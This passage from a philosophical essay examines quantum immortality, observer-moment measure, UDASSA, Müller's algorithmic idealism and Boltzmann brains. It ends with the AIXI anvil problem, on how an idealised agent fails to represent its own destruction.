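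O'Brien avoids this problem by considering only cases without a delay, such as *vacuum decay*. Physicists think that space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a bubble of more stable vacuum could form and expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. O'Brien also argues that there may be no fact about whether an interval exists between branching and observation. Isolating the disagreement this way is reasonable, but very few deaths are like vacuum decay.

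### Should expectation range only over experiences?

 

Peter J. Lewis proposed applying the third premise by dropping every outcome in which the player has no successor and renormalising the remaining probabilities. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, calls this "premature renormalization". The survivor will rightly be certain that she survived, but it doesn't follow that the player should have been certain of surviving before the first toss. Papineau thinks the player's expectations should match the probabilities relative to the branch she is in when she decides.

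Scaling up is harmless when it is used to answer a conditional question, such as what the player will observe if she observes anything after ten rounds. She will observe that she is alive. But that is equally true in a single world, where nobody would take it as a reason to play. According to O'Brien, Wallace similarly objects that if people should never expect what they can't experience, they shouldn't expect death in a single world either.

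O'Brien replies that in a single world the player's experience may end, whereas under many worlds she is sure to have a successor somewhere. This difference is real, but the argument now depends on David Lewis's claim that one surviving branch is good enough, however little weight it has. The fact that nobody experiences death does little to support that claim.

O'Brien thinks the two camps are answering different questions. Mortalists ask what will happen, and branch weights give the answer. Immortalists ask in which futures the player will find herself, so they treat branches without her as irrelevant. He compares the immortalists' question to asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one. Futures in which you stay childless don't affect the answer.

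The comparison also shows the limits of the immortalist's question, because nobody would use the answer about the child's home to work out how likely they are to have a child.

O'Brien then argues that mortalists can call immortalists irrational only if they accept either that some hidden fact makes one future person really *you*, or that there are objective facts about which outcomes a rational person must care about. Carroll and Wallace want a theory that contains little beyond the quantum state, so he expects them to dislike both options. If they accept neither, he thinks there is no fact about whether mortalists or immortalists are right.

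O'Brien then tries to decide between the views with a story. Physicists discover that a popular kind of reactor, in use for over twenty years, should have caused vacuum decay almost immediately. They conclude that many worlds is true and that people survive in only a tiny share of branches. He predicts that people would panic, then calm down, and eventually become immortalists because nobody can stay terrified for decades.

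The prediction may well be right, but it is weak evidence for immortalism. People who had survived for twenty years in a single world by luck would calm down too, and they would still be in danger. O'Brien admits that the converts' dead counterparts, who have no opinions, far outnumber them.

### Mallah's argument from declining measure

Mallah thinks immortalists confuse a probability with an amount. He uses *measure* for the amount of consciousness that has a certain experience, which is like the number of minds that have it. He assumes that the measure in a branch is proportional to the branch's weight, and defines

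$$\text{effective probability of an outcome} = \frac{\text{measure that sees the outcome}}{\text{total measure}}$$

Ordinarily the total measure stays constant, so the probability of an outcome rises and falls with its measure. The device breaks this link by shrinking the total. After ten rounds, the successors who see survival have 1/1024 of the player's original measure. That is also the total remaining, so the effective probability of seeing survival is 1. Mallah thinks the player should care about the shrinking total, which for practical purposes is the same as a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of death.

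Mallah sees no way for the surviving branch to keep all of the player's original measure, because events in one branch don't physically affect the others. He also points out that if the heads branch alone contained as much consciousness as there was before the toss, a toss that killed nobody would double the total. Measuring a particle's spin would also add consciousness to the world, as having a baby does.

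Measure also explains why Lewis's story about the travellers doesn't support playing. The company turns one person into two and then kills one, so the amount of consciousness is the same as before. Quantum branching divides the existing amount between branches, so killing the player in one of two equal branches leaves only half of it. Someone could therefore be willing to use the company's machine and still refuse to play.

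Turchin replies that timelines may merge as minds become simpler, which could make up for the lost measure. This might help someone very old with few memories, but it doesn't help a healthy player who expects to remember the last ten rounds.

### Relative and absolute self-sampling

Behind these disagreements are two rules for what an observer should expect. Both deal with *observer-moments*, which are very short stretches of experience. People who discussed quantum immortality on internet mailing lists named the rules as follows:

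- *Relative self-sampling*: treat your next observer-moment as a random choice, by branch weight, from those that continue your present one.
- *Absolute self-sampling*: treat your present observer-moment as a random choice, by measure, from all the observer-moments there are.

Under relative self-sampling, the player survives every round with probability 1, because only branches with a successor contain a next moment. This holds however many rounds she plays and however small the surviving weight gets.

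Absolute self-sampling doesn't treat the "next" moment differently from any other. If the rounds are a minute apart, the player's measure is 1 in the minute before the first round, 1/2 in the minute after it, and so on down to 1/1024 in the minute after the tenth. These eleven numbers add up to 2047/1024. A random moment from the eleven minutes, weighted by measure, therefore has about a 50% chance of coming before the first round and a 1 in 2,047 chance of coming after the tenth.

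Mallah uses this way of sampling to argue against immortality in general. If people kept their full measure and lived forever, almost all observer-moments would belong to people far older than any normal human. We find ourselves at normal ages, so we probably aren't immortal. He accepts that the measure of very old people might never reach zero, provided it shrinks fast enough to keep their total share small.

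Tegmark took this argument seriously. He wrote that if quantum immortality were true, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet". But a strict believer in relative self-sampling can reject the argument by saying that she is thirty because she was twenty-nine a year ago, and that her present moment is not a random sample from her whole life. The argument works only against people who believe in quantum immortality and also accept absolute self-sampling.

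Relative self-sampling can make serious injury the outcome a person should expect. Suppose an accident kills someone in 98% of the branch weight, cripples him in 1.9% and leaves him unharmed in 0.1%. If he counts only the branches he survives, he should expect to be crippled with 95% probability. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) describes Lewis's warning that this kind of immortality would leave us crippled, lonely and deathly ill without ever dying. Turchin, who takes multiverse immortality seriously, considers it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because he thinks suicide would probably lead to serious injury and would never end suffering.

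The rule must also specify how far ahead to look. In *Visualization of observer moment measure*, Kwinter (2005) simulated a man staggering across a bridge, stepping straight ahead, left or right at random. Eleven steps allow 177,147 sequences, of which 153,273 got him across a straight bridge. With a hole in the bridge, only 82,782 did. Kwinter counted only the successful sequences and found that in them the man veered away from the hole before reaching it.

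A simpler case shows what is wrong with looking ahead like this. A fair quantum coin sends a woman left, where she is safe, or right, where she must play one round with the device. One step ahead, she has a successor on each side, so she should expect to go right with probability 1/2. If she counts only the branches in which she survives to the end, the left has weight 1/2 and the right has weight 1/4, so her probability of going right drops to 1/3. But half of the weight goes right, and her successors there are alive to observe it, so the later danger shouldn't change the probability from 1/2.

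### What do ten survivals show about many worlds?

Suppose the player gives many worlds a probability of 1% and then survives ten rounds. If she was certain to survive under many worlds but had only a 1/1024 chance in a single world, her probability for many worlds rises to 91% by Bayes' theorem. Lewis and Tegmark both thought that a survivor would have such evidence for many worlds. If her chance was 1/1024 under both theories, the probability stays at 1%.

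Even on the immortalist view, only the player gets this evidence. A friend watching the experiment has a 1/1024 chance of seeing the player survive under either theory. So they could share everything they had seen and still disagree, with the player at 91% and the friend at 1%. Thomas's point about Jack and Jill applies here too, because they differ only in who they are.

Mallah reaches the mortalist answer with absolute self-sampling. If 200 people out of ten billion play one round, about 100 survive in a single world, and half of the players' measure survives under many worlds. Either way, the effective probability of being a survivor is about 100 in ten billion.

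He allows one exception. If the player were the only observer who ever existed, played many rounds and then lived for a long time, her survival would be evidence for many worlds, because in a single world probably no observer would have been left. Even then, another round would halve her measure.

According to O'Brien, Papineau argues that many worlds guarantees only that *someone* survives. The player also learns that she is that person, which he says is no more likely under many worlds. O'Brien objects that this argument depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On Derek Parfit's view, being the same person consists only of facts such as continuity of memory and character. "I am the survivor" is then trivial, because after the experiment there is nobody else for her to be.

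The argument works better on David Lewis's theory of identity, in which there were two exactly similar people all along and the toss only separates them, because the player can then learn which of the two she was. This theory gives Papineau his best defence against Lewis's lecture.

O'Brien adds that Papineau's argument has the same form as the philosopher Roger White's argument about fine-tuning. White argued that the existence of many other universes doesn't make it any more likely that *this* one permits life. O'Brien thinks that either both arguments succeed or both fail, so mortalists who follow Papineau would have to stop using many universes to explain fine-tuning.

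Mortalists may have a simpler reply. Like the prisoner facing the firing squad, the player can update from what she believed beforehand. If she matched her expectations to branch weights, she gave herself a 1/1024 chance of surviving under both theories, and she doesn't need a theory of who the survivor is. O'Brien objects that a similar reply still makes assumptions about identity. But the player only needs to remember what she used to believe, and Parfit's view allows for that. With fine-tuning, we have no such earlier beliefs, so mortalists who reply this way can still use many universes to explain it.

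### Guessing a digit of pi

In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin describe a case in which certainty about surviving seems to give people knowledge of mathematics. A man who doesn't know the tenth digit of pi guesses it and goes to sleep. While he sleeps, a machine tosses seven quantum coins and kills him unless his guess is right or all seven coins land heads.

His guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it is right he survives in every branch, and if it is wrong he survives in branches with a total weight of 1/128. When he wakes up, the probability that he guessed right is

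$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{128}} \approx 0.93$$

A problem arises if he believes in quantum immortality and is certain that he will wake up. He then knows that he will be 93% confident in the morning, so it seems that he should be 93% confident already. That can't be right, because he has no evidence about pi, and the same reasoning would have made him 93% confident of any other digit he had guessed.

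A mortalist doesn't have this problem. Before he falls asleep, the man has a 10.7% chance of waking up, and if he does, his guess has a 93% chance of being right. If he never wakes up, his guess was wrong. Averaging over both possibilities gives 10%, the confidence he started with.

An immortalist can avoid the absurd conclusion by following each path separately, an option Miller and Turchin discuss. The man is then certain to survive even if his guess is wrong, because seven heads come up in some branch. He is equally certain to survive if it is right, so his survival is no evidence about the digit.

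| | Chance of waking up | Confidence in the guess before sleeping | Confidence after waking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting branches without a successor | 10.7% | 10% | 93% |
| Following each path to a survivor | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Pooling all the survivors | 100% | 93% | 93% |

Following each path keeps his beliefs consistent over time, but it makes survivors bad at judging whether they guessed right. Suppose 1,280 people play, each with a different digit of pi to guess, and 128 of them guess right. All 128 wake up, along with about 9 of the other 1,152. Survivors who are still only 10% confident in their guesses would bet heavily against them, and about 93% of these survivors would lose.

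Miller and Turchin consider giving up on probabilities (or ignoring quantum immortality), accepting the 93% before sleep, or supposing that future survival affects what people observe now. They find the first two so unsatisfactory that they take the third seriously, but it has the same fault as looking ahead on the bridge. Ignoring quantum immortality is better than they suggest, because it is the only option in the table under which the man neither learns about pi without calculating anything nor misjudges his guess after waking.

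### The anthropic trilemma

Yudkowsky raised a related problem in a 2009 essay, *The Anthropic Trilemma*. In a version with round numbers, a man who runs as a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning and pauses himself before the draw. If he wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of him, wakes them all for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and then merges them back into one. If he loses, he wakes up without being copied.

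If expectation follows the number of copies, then five seconds after waking up he should expect to be a winner by about a million to one. But after fifteen seconds there is at most one of him, and the chance that he won is still one in a million. As Miller and Turchin summarise the essay, Yudkowsky saw three ways to respond, none of them attractive:

- The man really can make himself experience winning by arranging to copy himself afterwards.
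- He should expect to be a winner after five seconds and a loser after fifteen. But no winner ever turns into a loser, so this breaks the rules of probability.
- It makes no sense for him to anticipate waking up as himself tomorrow rather than as Britney Spears.

One further option is to deny that a trillion identical copies have any more experience than one. Another is to use branch weights, which can't be multiplied at will because quantum branching only divides the existing weight.

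The device raises the winners' share by removing losers, whereas the lottery trick raises it by adding winners. Mallah answers that the player loses measure by using the device. This doesn't settle the lottery, because his formula multiplies a branch's weight by the number of distinct observers in it, so copies made inside a single branch do add measure.

### The copy-then-kill bet

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a bet that uses copying and killing to take chocolate from an agent. The bet is meant to show that programs in the universal prior are poor descriptions of physical worlds.

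Omega, an imaginary being with great powers, tosses a coin to decide whether to copy an agent. If a hypothesis describes a whole physical world, the agent needs extra information to specify which person in that world it is. Specifying one of two copies takes one extra bit, which halves the weight of each. So the agent assigns probability 1/2 to not having been copied and 1/4 to being each copy.

Later, Omega shoots one particular copy, without telling the survivor that there ever was another. Only one person is left to point to, so the extra bit is no longer necessary, and the agent goes back to 1/2 for "not copied" and 1/2 for "copied". Omega offers the agent two deals before the shooting and one after it, with these payoffs in chocolate bars:

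| | Not copied | Copy that Omega shoots | Copy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second deal | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Third deal, after the shooting | −2 | none | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The agent accepts all three deals because, by its own probabilities, they are worth 0.05, 0.125 and 0.05 bars on average. But it can't make a net gain in any of the cases, and both copies make a net loss.

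One commenter replied that the agent makes a mistake after the shooting. When it finds that it hasn't been shot, it should rule out being the doomed copy and keep the other two possibilities in the same ratio as before, which gives probabilities of 2/3 for "not copied" and 1/3 for "surviving copy". The third deal would then lose about 0.63 bars on average, so the agent would refuse it.

The agent makes the mistake that Papineau finds in the argument for expecting to survive. It adds the dead copy's one-quarter probability to the surviving copy's, as if killing one copy made it more likely that the agent had been copied.

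The post expresses some doubt about this. If everyone knows in advance which copy Omega will spare, "the one who survives" is a short description, so the agent might not need the extra bit after the shooting. A commenter replied that this description is just as short before the shooting. In that case, the survivor should have had more weight all along, and the shooting still gives the agent no reason to change the odds between the survivor and the agent that Omega never copied.

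Another commenter thought the example was unfair, because the universal prior is only supposed to predict an agent's observations. If each program describes one stream of observations, the programs that predict a shot lose their weight when no shot comes, as any program does when its prediction fails. No weight passes to the survivor, and the agent turns down the third deal.

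## Theories that give probabilities to observer states

The disagreement about the chocolate bet was partly about whether a program in the universal prior describes a whole world or a single stream of observations.

Two theories turn these options into general accounts of what an observer should expect. Both give probabilities to *observer states*, meaning all the information in an observer at one moment, including its memory. UDASSA counts the bits needed to specify a world and the bits needed to locate an observer in it. Algorithmic idealism starts from the observer alone, without assuming a world.

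### A world and a way to find the observer

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDASSA on a mailing list in the late 1990s but later gave it up. The name combines the *universal distribution* (also called the universal prior) and the *absolute self-selection assumption* (also called absolute self-sampling). The programmer Hal Finney explained the theory in *Summary of UDASSA*.

Finney treats each moment of an observer's experience as a string of bits. The *measure* of a string is its probability under the universal distribution. You are more likely to find yourself in a moment with higher measure. Finney admits that this raises odd questions, such as whether you might be a table or the number 3.

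Many programs can print the same moment. Finney strongly suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe, and the second selects an observer in it. If $p$ is the first part and $q$ the second, the measure of a moment $x$ is then roughly

$$m(x) \approx \sum_{(p,q)\ \text{that print}\ x} 2^{-(\ell(p)+\ell(q))}$$

Suppose that a moment contains a million bits and that only four programs print it:

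| What the program does | Bits for the world | Bits to find the observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates a huge world with simple laws | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Generates a small world with complicated laws | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Runs every possible program in turn | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| Prints the moment bit by bit | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The laws of the small world take 200 more bits, but its observer is so much easier to find that the small world has $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times the weight of the huge world. The program that runs all the others has the shortest code for its "world", but this gives it no advantage, because its second part has to pick out the small world from everything else before it can find the observer.

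Finney also holds that each exact copy of a moment adds to its weight. If the huge world contained $2^{40}$ copies of the moment, each with its own 300-bit address, their combined weight would equal that of the small world.

Hutter made a similar calculation in *A Complete Theory of Everything (Will Be Subjective)* (2010). He argues that a theory of everything is incomplete until it specifies the observer's location in the world, and he prefers the theory whose descriptions of the world and of that location have the smallest total length. Hutter uses this total to choose a theory for an observer's whole history, whereas UDASSA converts it into a probability of being at a particular moment.

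On either approach, most unobserved things count against a theory little or not at all. A galaxy that has moved out of reach can count against a theory only if it makes the observer harder to find. Singling out one of eight billion people takes just 33 bits, but singling out an observer in a multiverse may take far more.

UDASSA is less helpful on termination, because a future without observations contains no observer-moments and so has no measure. Finney writes that if we face a low-measure future and a high-measure one, we should expect to experience the second. This compares futures that contain experiences, so it can't give the probability that there will be none. As in Mallah's account, a woman with an even chance of dying tonight will have half as much measure tomorrow, but UDASSA has no rule for which moment follows which.

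### What would the second part of the program look like?

In the example, I made up the numbers of bits needed to find the observer, and those numbers determined the outcome. Nobody knows how to estimate the real numbers, or even what kind of instruction the bits would encode.

Suppose two people wake up in identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2 on the outside, and the shortest description that locates each person is their room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 2 takes two. If a theory halves the probability for each extra digit, each person should think they are twice as likely to be in room 1, and should be willing to pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they are. Together they would pay $1.32 for two tickets that always pay exactly a dollar in total, and the room numbers seem to be a very bad reason for either of them to expect to be in room 1.

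A supporter can reply that the shortest program probably doesn't use door numbers, and that people who don't know what it uses instead should treat the rooms alike. That's sensible, but treating the rooms alike doesn't require UDASSA. Unequal weights have one clear advantage. If a world contains infinitely many copies of someone, they can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

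The computer scientist Paul Christiano applied UDASSA to a mind running on a computer with wires two atoms thick. Splitting every wire lengthwise leaves two computers with wires one atom thick. Christiano argued that the mind's total weight stays the same, because a program could already find it by pointing to either layer of atoms. So nobody has to decide when during the splitting one mind became two.

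But the argument also implies that a mind should pay to move to a computer with thicker wires, although it would never notice the difference. The argument works only if the shortest program finds minds by pointing to atoms. A program that listed all the computers and picked one would give thick wires no advantage. The shortest program might not even have separate parts for laws and coordinates, since some of the same bits could serve as both.

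### Starting from the observer

Algorithmic idealism avoids having to find an observer in a world, because it doesn't begin with a world. The physicist Markus Müller, who also showed that one attempt to define a natural machine fails, has developed it over several years. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, derived the theory from one postulate: an observer's next observation has whatever chance universal induction would assign to it. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, presents a framework with two postulates and several possible mathematical versions. In the simplest version, the *bit model*, they amount to this:

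1. At any moment, an observer is in some state $x$, which is a finite string of bits.
2. A moment later, the observer is in a longer state $xy$, with probability $P(y \mid x)$, where $P$ is the normalised universal prior.

Müller stresses that $P$ doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall, even if it's too simple to expect anything. Its state could contain information about the edge that the insect isn't aware of. The chance depends only on that state, not on any other facts about the world.

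Every finite string counts as the state of some conceivable observer, though hardly any of these states resemble a person's. In his 2026 talk *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller adds that all the states "exist" whether or not any world contains them.

Because $P$ is normalised, every observer is certain to have a next state, so none can terminate. Müller calls this *subjective immortality*. Unlike quantum immortality, it doesn't need a branch in which the observer's body survives.

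In Müller's theory, an observer is certain to have a next state because Müller chose to normalise the universal prior, which the theory of that prior does not require. If Müller had left the prior unnormalised and, like Martin and colleagues, interpreted its missing probability as a chance of death, every observer would have some chance of dying at every step. Both theories would use the same programs with the same weights.

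### How a world can appear

If there are only observer states, we need to explain why things seem to happen in a world with stable laws. Müller's argument begins with *persistent regularities*. For any yes-or-no test that a computer can apply to an observer's states, if every state so far has passed, the chance that the next one passes gets closer to 1 as the number of states grows.

This is because a program that breaks the pattern has to specify when, just as a program that stops does. A program needs around 20 extra bits to break the pattern after exactly 1,000,003 states, so it has about a millionth of the weight of a similar program that continues the pattern. Lattimore and colleagues proved a similar theorem about partly predictable sequences for the same normalised prior.

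A regularity is much less than a world. Müller defines a candidate world $W$ as a random process that a computer could simulate, together with a rule for reading the observer's state off it. This is UDASSA's pair of a world and a way to find the observer, but here it isn't part of the postulates. Let $\mu_W$ be the chances of observer states according to $W$, and $K(W)$ the length in bits of the shortest description of $W$. The theorem in Müller's talk is that, with a probability of at least $2^{-K(W)}$,

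$$|P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - \mu_W(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)| \to 0$$

as the number of observations $n$ grows. The proof combines two facts about the universal prior:

1. If the observations really came from $W$, the universal prior's forecasts would converge to those of $W$ with probability 1.
2. The universal prior gives any event at least $2^{-K(W)}$ times the probability that $W$ gives it.

The forecasts converge to those of $W$ with probability 1 under $W$, and therefore with probability at least $2^{-K(W)}$ under $P$.

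So an observer can come to see exactly what someone living in $W$ would see. Müller expects such a world to have simple laws, though its history will usually be complicated, just as a fair coin has a simple law but produces a complicated record. He adds that such processes typically start in a simple state, and compares this to the Big Bang.

For a world that takes 500 bits to describe, the theorem guarantees a probability of only $2^{-500}$. The guaranteed minimum is higher for simpler worlds, but the minimums for all worlds together needn't add up to anything close to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some simple world will almost certainly appear.

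The observer in the bit model also never forgets, because its state only gets longer. Müller calls the model incomplete for this reason. Real observers forget a lot, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

### When one observer watches another

Suppose Alice's world contains another person, Bob, and a computer could work out Bob's state from the state of her world. The laws of her world then give probabilities for how his state will change. Algorithmic probability also gives probabilities for what an observer in that state will experience next. The postulates do not require these two sets of probabilities to match.

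Müller proves that the two sets of chances converge as Bob's state grows. Roughly, the state has to be complex compared with the laws that govern it in Alice's world, so that it contains enough information for universal induction to detect those laws. If the state is much simpler than the laws, the chances can differ. Alice would then see Bob behave normally while the observer in Bob's state experienced something else. Müller once called such a Bob a *probabilistic zombie*, and now calls him a *probabilistic changeling*.

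Suppose that Bob is a simulation on Alice's computer and she switches it off. In her world, Bob has no next state. But in Müller's theory, the probabilities of Bob's next states depend only on his present state, which is the same whether or not she switches the computer off. For years his states have followed the laws of the simulated world, so his most likely next state is one in which those laws still hold. The theory doesn't require anything to compute that state for Bob to experience it.

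This is why Müller's updated paper, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), holds that shutting down a simulation does not generally end its inhabitants' experience. This is an unusual view of unobserved continuations. Alice will never observe what happens to Bob after the shutdown, and she could not, even in principle, name a physical process that produces it.

The convergence theorem doesn't help here. After the shutdown, the laws of Alice's world give no chances for Bob's next state, so his own chances have nothing to converge to. Someone who denies that algorithmic probabilities are chances of experiencing something can accept all the mathematics and still think that Bob's experience stops when the computer shuts down.

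In his talk, Müller also describes a newer version, the *Parfit graph model*, which he plans to publish in 2026 or 2027. In it, every observer wanders forever at random through all the observer states, "restarting" life at different times and in different mathematical universes. He says little about how it works, so this prediction is hard to assess.

### Boltzmann brains

In some cosmological models, the universe lasts so long that random fluctuations occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of an ordinary life, which falls apart almost immediately. Such a *Boltzmann brain* could be in your exact state. If there were a trillion of them for every ordinary person in that state, and you were equally likely to be any one of these observers, you would almost certainly be about to fall apart. Since this doesn't happen, some cosmologists conclude that the models must be wrong.

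Müller thinks you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. On his theory, you and the brains share a single observer state, so the bet can only be about what that state will change into. An ordinary next moment continues the regularities in your experience, whereas a Boltzmann brain's next moment breaks nearly all of them. If describing the break takes 40 extra bits, its probability is about one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of brains, so Müller concludes that cosmologists can't reject a model for predicting too many of them.

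Some programs in the universal prior simulate a universe full of Boltzmann brains and pick one at random. If such a program predicted at every moment that you were about to fall apart, it would have lost nearly all its weight within the first few seconds of your life.

In UDASSA the number of brains does matter, because copies count. Suppose that a universe has $2^{300}$ places and that Boltzmann brains in your state occupy $2^{100}$ of them. A full address takes 300 bits. You live near the beginning of time, so your address takes only 150. Then

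$$\text{all the Boltzmann brains: } 2^{100} \times 2^{-300} = 2^{-200} \qquad \text{you: } 2^{-150}$$

The odds are $2^{50}$ to 1 that you are the ordinary person, even though the brains outnumber that person by $2^{100}$ to 1. This assumes that the shortest program finds observers by their addresses. If it instead chose at random among all the brains in your state, the odds would be $2^{100}$ to 1 that you are one of the brains that outnumber the ordinary person.

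Müller's answer doesn't depend on addresses, but it does depend on his postulates. His claims have quite different kinds of support:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Forecasts from the universal prior come to match any computable law that generates the observations | A theorem about the prior |
| An observer's chances come to match those of a world $W$ with probability at least $2^{-K(W)}$ | A theorem, if $P$ gives the observer's chances |
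| $P$ gives the observer's chances | A postulate |
| There is always a next observer state | The choice to normalise $P$ |
| The number of Boltzmann brains is irrelevant | The postulate that chances depend only on the observer's state |
| An ordinary next moment is more likely than falling apart | The postulates, plus the persistence of regularities |
| Bob's experience continues after the shutdown | The postulates, plus the view that states occur without anything to compute them |

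### The duplicated observer

Müller's talk includes a case much like the robot vacuum cleaner's, except that both successors wake up. A machine copies a woman called Freya while she sleeps. One copy wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room. Before she falls asleep, what probability should Freya give to seeing blue?

Müller argues that classical physics has no answer. Outsiders can test everything it predicts, including probabilities, by repeating an experiment and counting. But each time they duplicate Freya, they find one copy who saw blue and one who saw green. This result fits a probability of 1/2 no better than 9/10. He calls the general problem *Restriction A*: for some experiments, physical theories can't give joint probabilities for what all the agents will observe.

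According to algorithmic idealism, the chance exists and depends on how easy it is to describe each next state given Freya's present one. If the shortest programs that lead to blue were one bit shorter than those that lead to green, and these shortest programs contributed almost all of the total weight, the chance of blue would be 2/3.

But changing the machine can make a difference of far more than one bit. Müller deals with the choice of machine by letting $P$ be any of a set of distributions that all agree in the limit. This works for laws that an observer has seen confirmed many times, but it doesn't help Freya, who has never been through a duplication.

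Her lack of experience matters even more if the machine makes 99 copies who wake in green rooms and one who wakes in a blue room. Some programs that fit her history would pick one of the copies at random, which gives blue a chance of 1%. Others would pick one of the two colours at random, which gives blue a chance of 50%. These programs have predicted the same observations until now, so only their lengths can distinguish them. Here Müller's theory shares UDASSA's problem of how to find the observer.

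He also describes a variant he devised with his student Caroline Jones. Someone copies Freya and her friend Wigner into 1,000 identical laboratories and tosses a fair coin in each. If the coin lands heads, a machine duplicates that laboratory's Freya again, but not its Wigner. Everyone then wakes up, knowing the setup, and can pay 66 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if their laboratory's coin landed heads.

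About 500 coins land heads, so about 1,000 Freyas are in laboratories with heads and 500 are in laboratories with tails. If all the Freyas buy tickets, they gain $10 in total. The Wigners, with 500 in each group, would lose $160 if they all bought tickets. It seems each Freya should give heads a probability of 2/3 while the Wigner beside her gives it 1/2, although both know how the experiment works.

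The argument uses the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that people in similar positions should think themselves equally likely to be in any of those positions. Jones and Müller prove that this principle is incompatible with two others, one against updating on irrelevant information and one requiring consistent probabilities. Müller sees such cases as a reason to start from each observer's own chances instead of from facts about a shared world. A reader more attached to a shared world could give up Elga's principle instead.

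### Can a prior that favours patterns allow for chance?

Both theories give higher probability to strings with short descriptions, but records of quantum measurements look completely random. This is a smaller problem for Müller than it may seem, because his candidate worlds can have probabilistic laws. A short program can assign probability 1/2 to each outcome of a quantum coin toss, and the theorem then allows the observer's chances to converge to that value for each toss.

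The universal prior still disagrees somewhat with quantum theory. Suppose a physicist is about to toss 30 fair quantum coins. Quantum theory gives "all heads" a probability of $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. If it takes 20 extra bits to write a law that these particular coins all land heads, the universal prior gives that outcome a probability of roughly $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, which is a thousand times as high. The theorem permits this because it only requires the difference to shrink towards zero as the history grows, and a difference of one in a million is already small. The difference would be very hard to detect, because the law has to specify which coins it applies to, and this takes more bits as the number of past tosses increases.

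The problem is worse for UDASSA combined with many worlds, because the second part of the program has to find the observer's branch. If a quantum coin lands heads with branch weight 0.9, the program could use one bit for each toss, but that would make the two branches equally likely, contrary to the Born rule. To follow the rule, the program needs a code in which a branch of weight $w$ takes $-\log_2 w$ bits, about 0.15 for heads and 3.3 for tails.

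In a record with 90% heads, the Born rule's code saves about 0.53 bits per toss over the simpler code. Even if its instructions take 20 more bits to write, its total description is shorter after 38 tosses, so someone who has seen the Born rule hold should expect it to go on holding. But with those 20 extra bits, only about a millionth of the measure would belong to observers who see 90% heads, and our laboratory records would be very surprising under UDASSA. Its supporters need the Born rule's code to be about as short as the simpler one, and I know of no proof that it is.

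### Predictions that only one person can check

Müller's 2025 paper opens with a dying patient in 2048. A company will scan his brain, which will destroy his body, and simulate him on a computer a few days later. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says this isn't a question, because the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world: there is a human being now, and a computer will run a simulation later.

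Müller thinks the patient deserves an answer, which on his theory is a probability that depends on the information in the patient's state and on the structure of the simulation. But nobody else can check that probability because, as Müller points out, the simulated person would say he had woken up from his deathbed even if the patient had died and a new person with his memories had replaced him.

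The simulated person can't settle the matter either, since he would have the same memories in both cases. If the patient found himself somewhere else, he might know that the prediction that he would wake up in the simulation had failed, but he couldn't tell anyone at the hospital.

Müller replies that a single theory makes both the public and the private predictions, so the success of its public predictions is evidence for its private ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the photon, in which well-tested laws support a conclusion that nobody can test. Müller also counts it in the theory's favour that it predicts a world with simple laws, which standard physics assumes.

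The comparison with the photon is weaker than it looks, because physicists have tested the conservation of energy in situations where it could have failed. Algorithmic idealism agrees in the long run with any computable physics, so its public predictions would have succeeded just as well under different laws of nature. The doctor accepts the same public predictions but thinks the patient's experience ends with his body. No measurement in the hospital could favour Müller over the doctor, so the choice between them depends on which view is simpler.

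Müller argues that his theory is the simplest way to extend scientific induction to such cases, since it assumes only that induction works everywhere. The doctor could answer that he needs no extension, because he doesn't believe there is anything left to predict. In the talk, Müller objects that anyone can undergo such an experiment and the experiment will have an outcome, so it's implausible that we can say nothing about that outcome in advance. This is a good reply in Freya's case, where everyone agrees that someone will wake up and see a colour. It is much weaker for the patient, who asked the doctor whether he would be there to observe any outcome.

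## Agents that predict their own actions and their own destruction

The patient in Müller's story knew that the scan would destroy his brain and that he thought with it. AIXI can't represent the fact that it thinks with hardware that can be destroyed. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and return its observations and rewards. Such a program may simulate every transistor in a robot, but it never includes the process that chooses AIXI's actions.

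Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. A physical machine approximating AIXI would have no such protection, since heat, magnets and falling objects can change what a machine does next.

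### The anvil problem

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that such an agent can't properly represent its own destruction. The post is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. The difficulty is known as the *anvil problem*, after the example of a robot that drops an anvil on its own head. Rob's argument goes roughly like this:

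1. When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that it will choose all its later actions by the same formula, using everything it remembers.
2. This assumption is part of AIXI's definition, so no observation can weaken it.
3. In a real machine, the anvil would destroy the memory and the hardware that applies the formula.
4. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis that describes what the anvil would really do to it.

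Rob finds it hard to say what AIXI would expect instead. If grit sometimes gets on its camera lens, AIXI might expect to see more clearly once the camera is gone. It might also expect to lift heavier things without its clumsy body.

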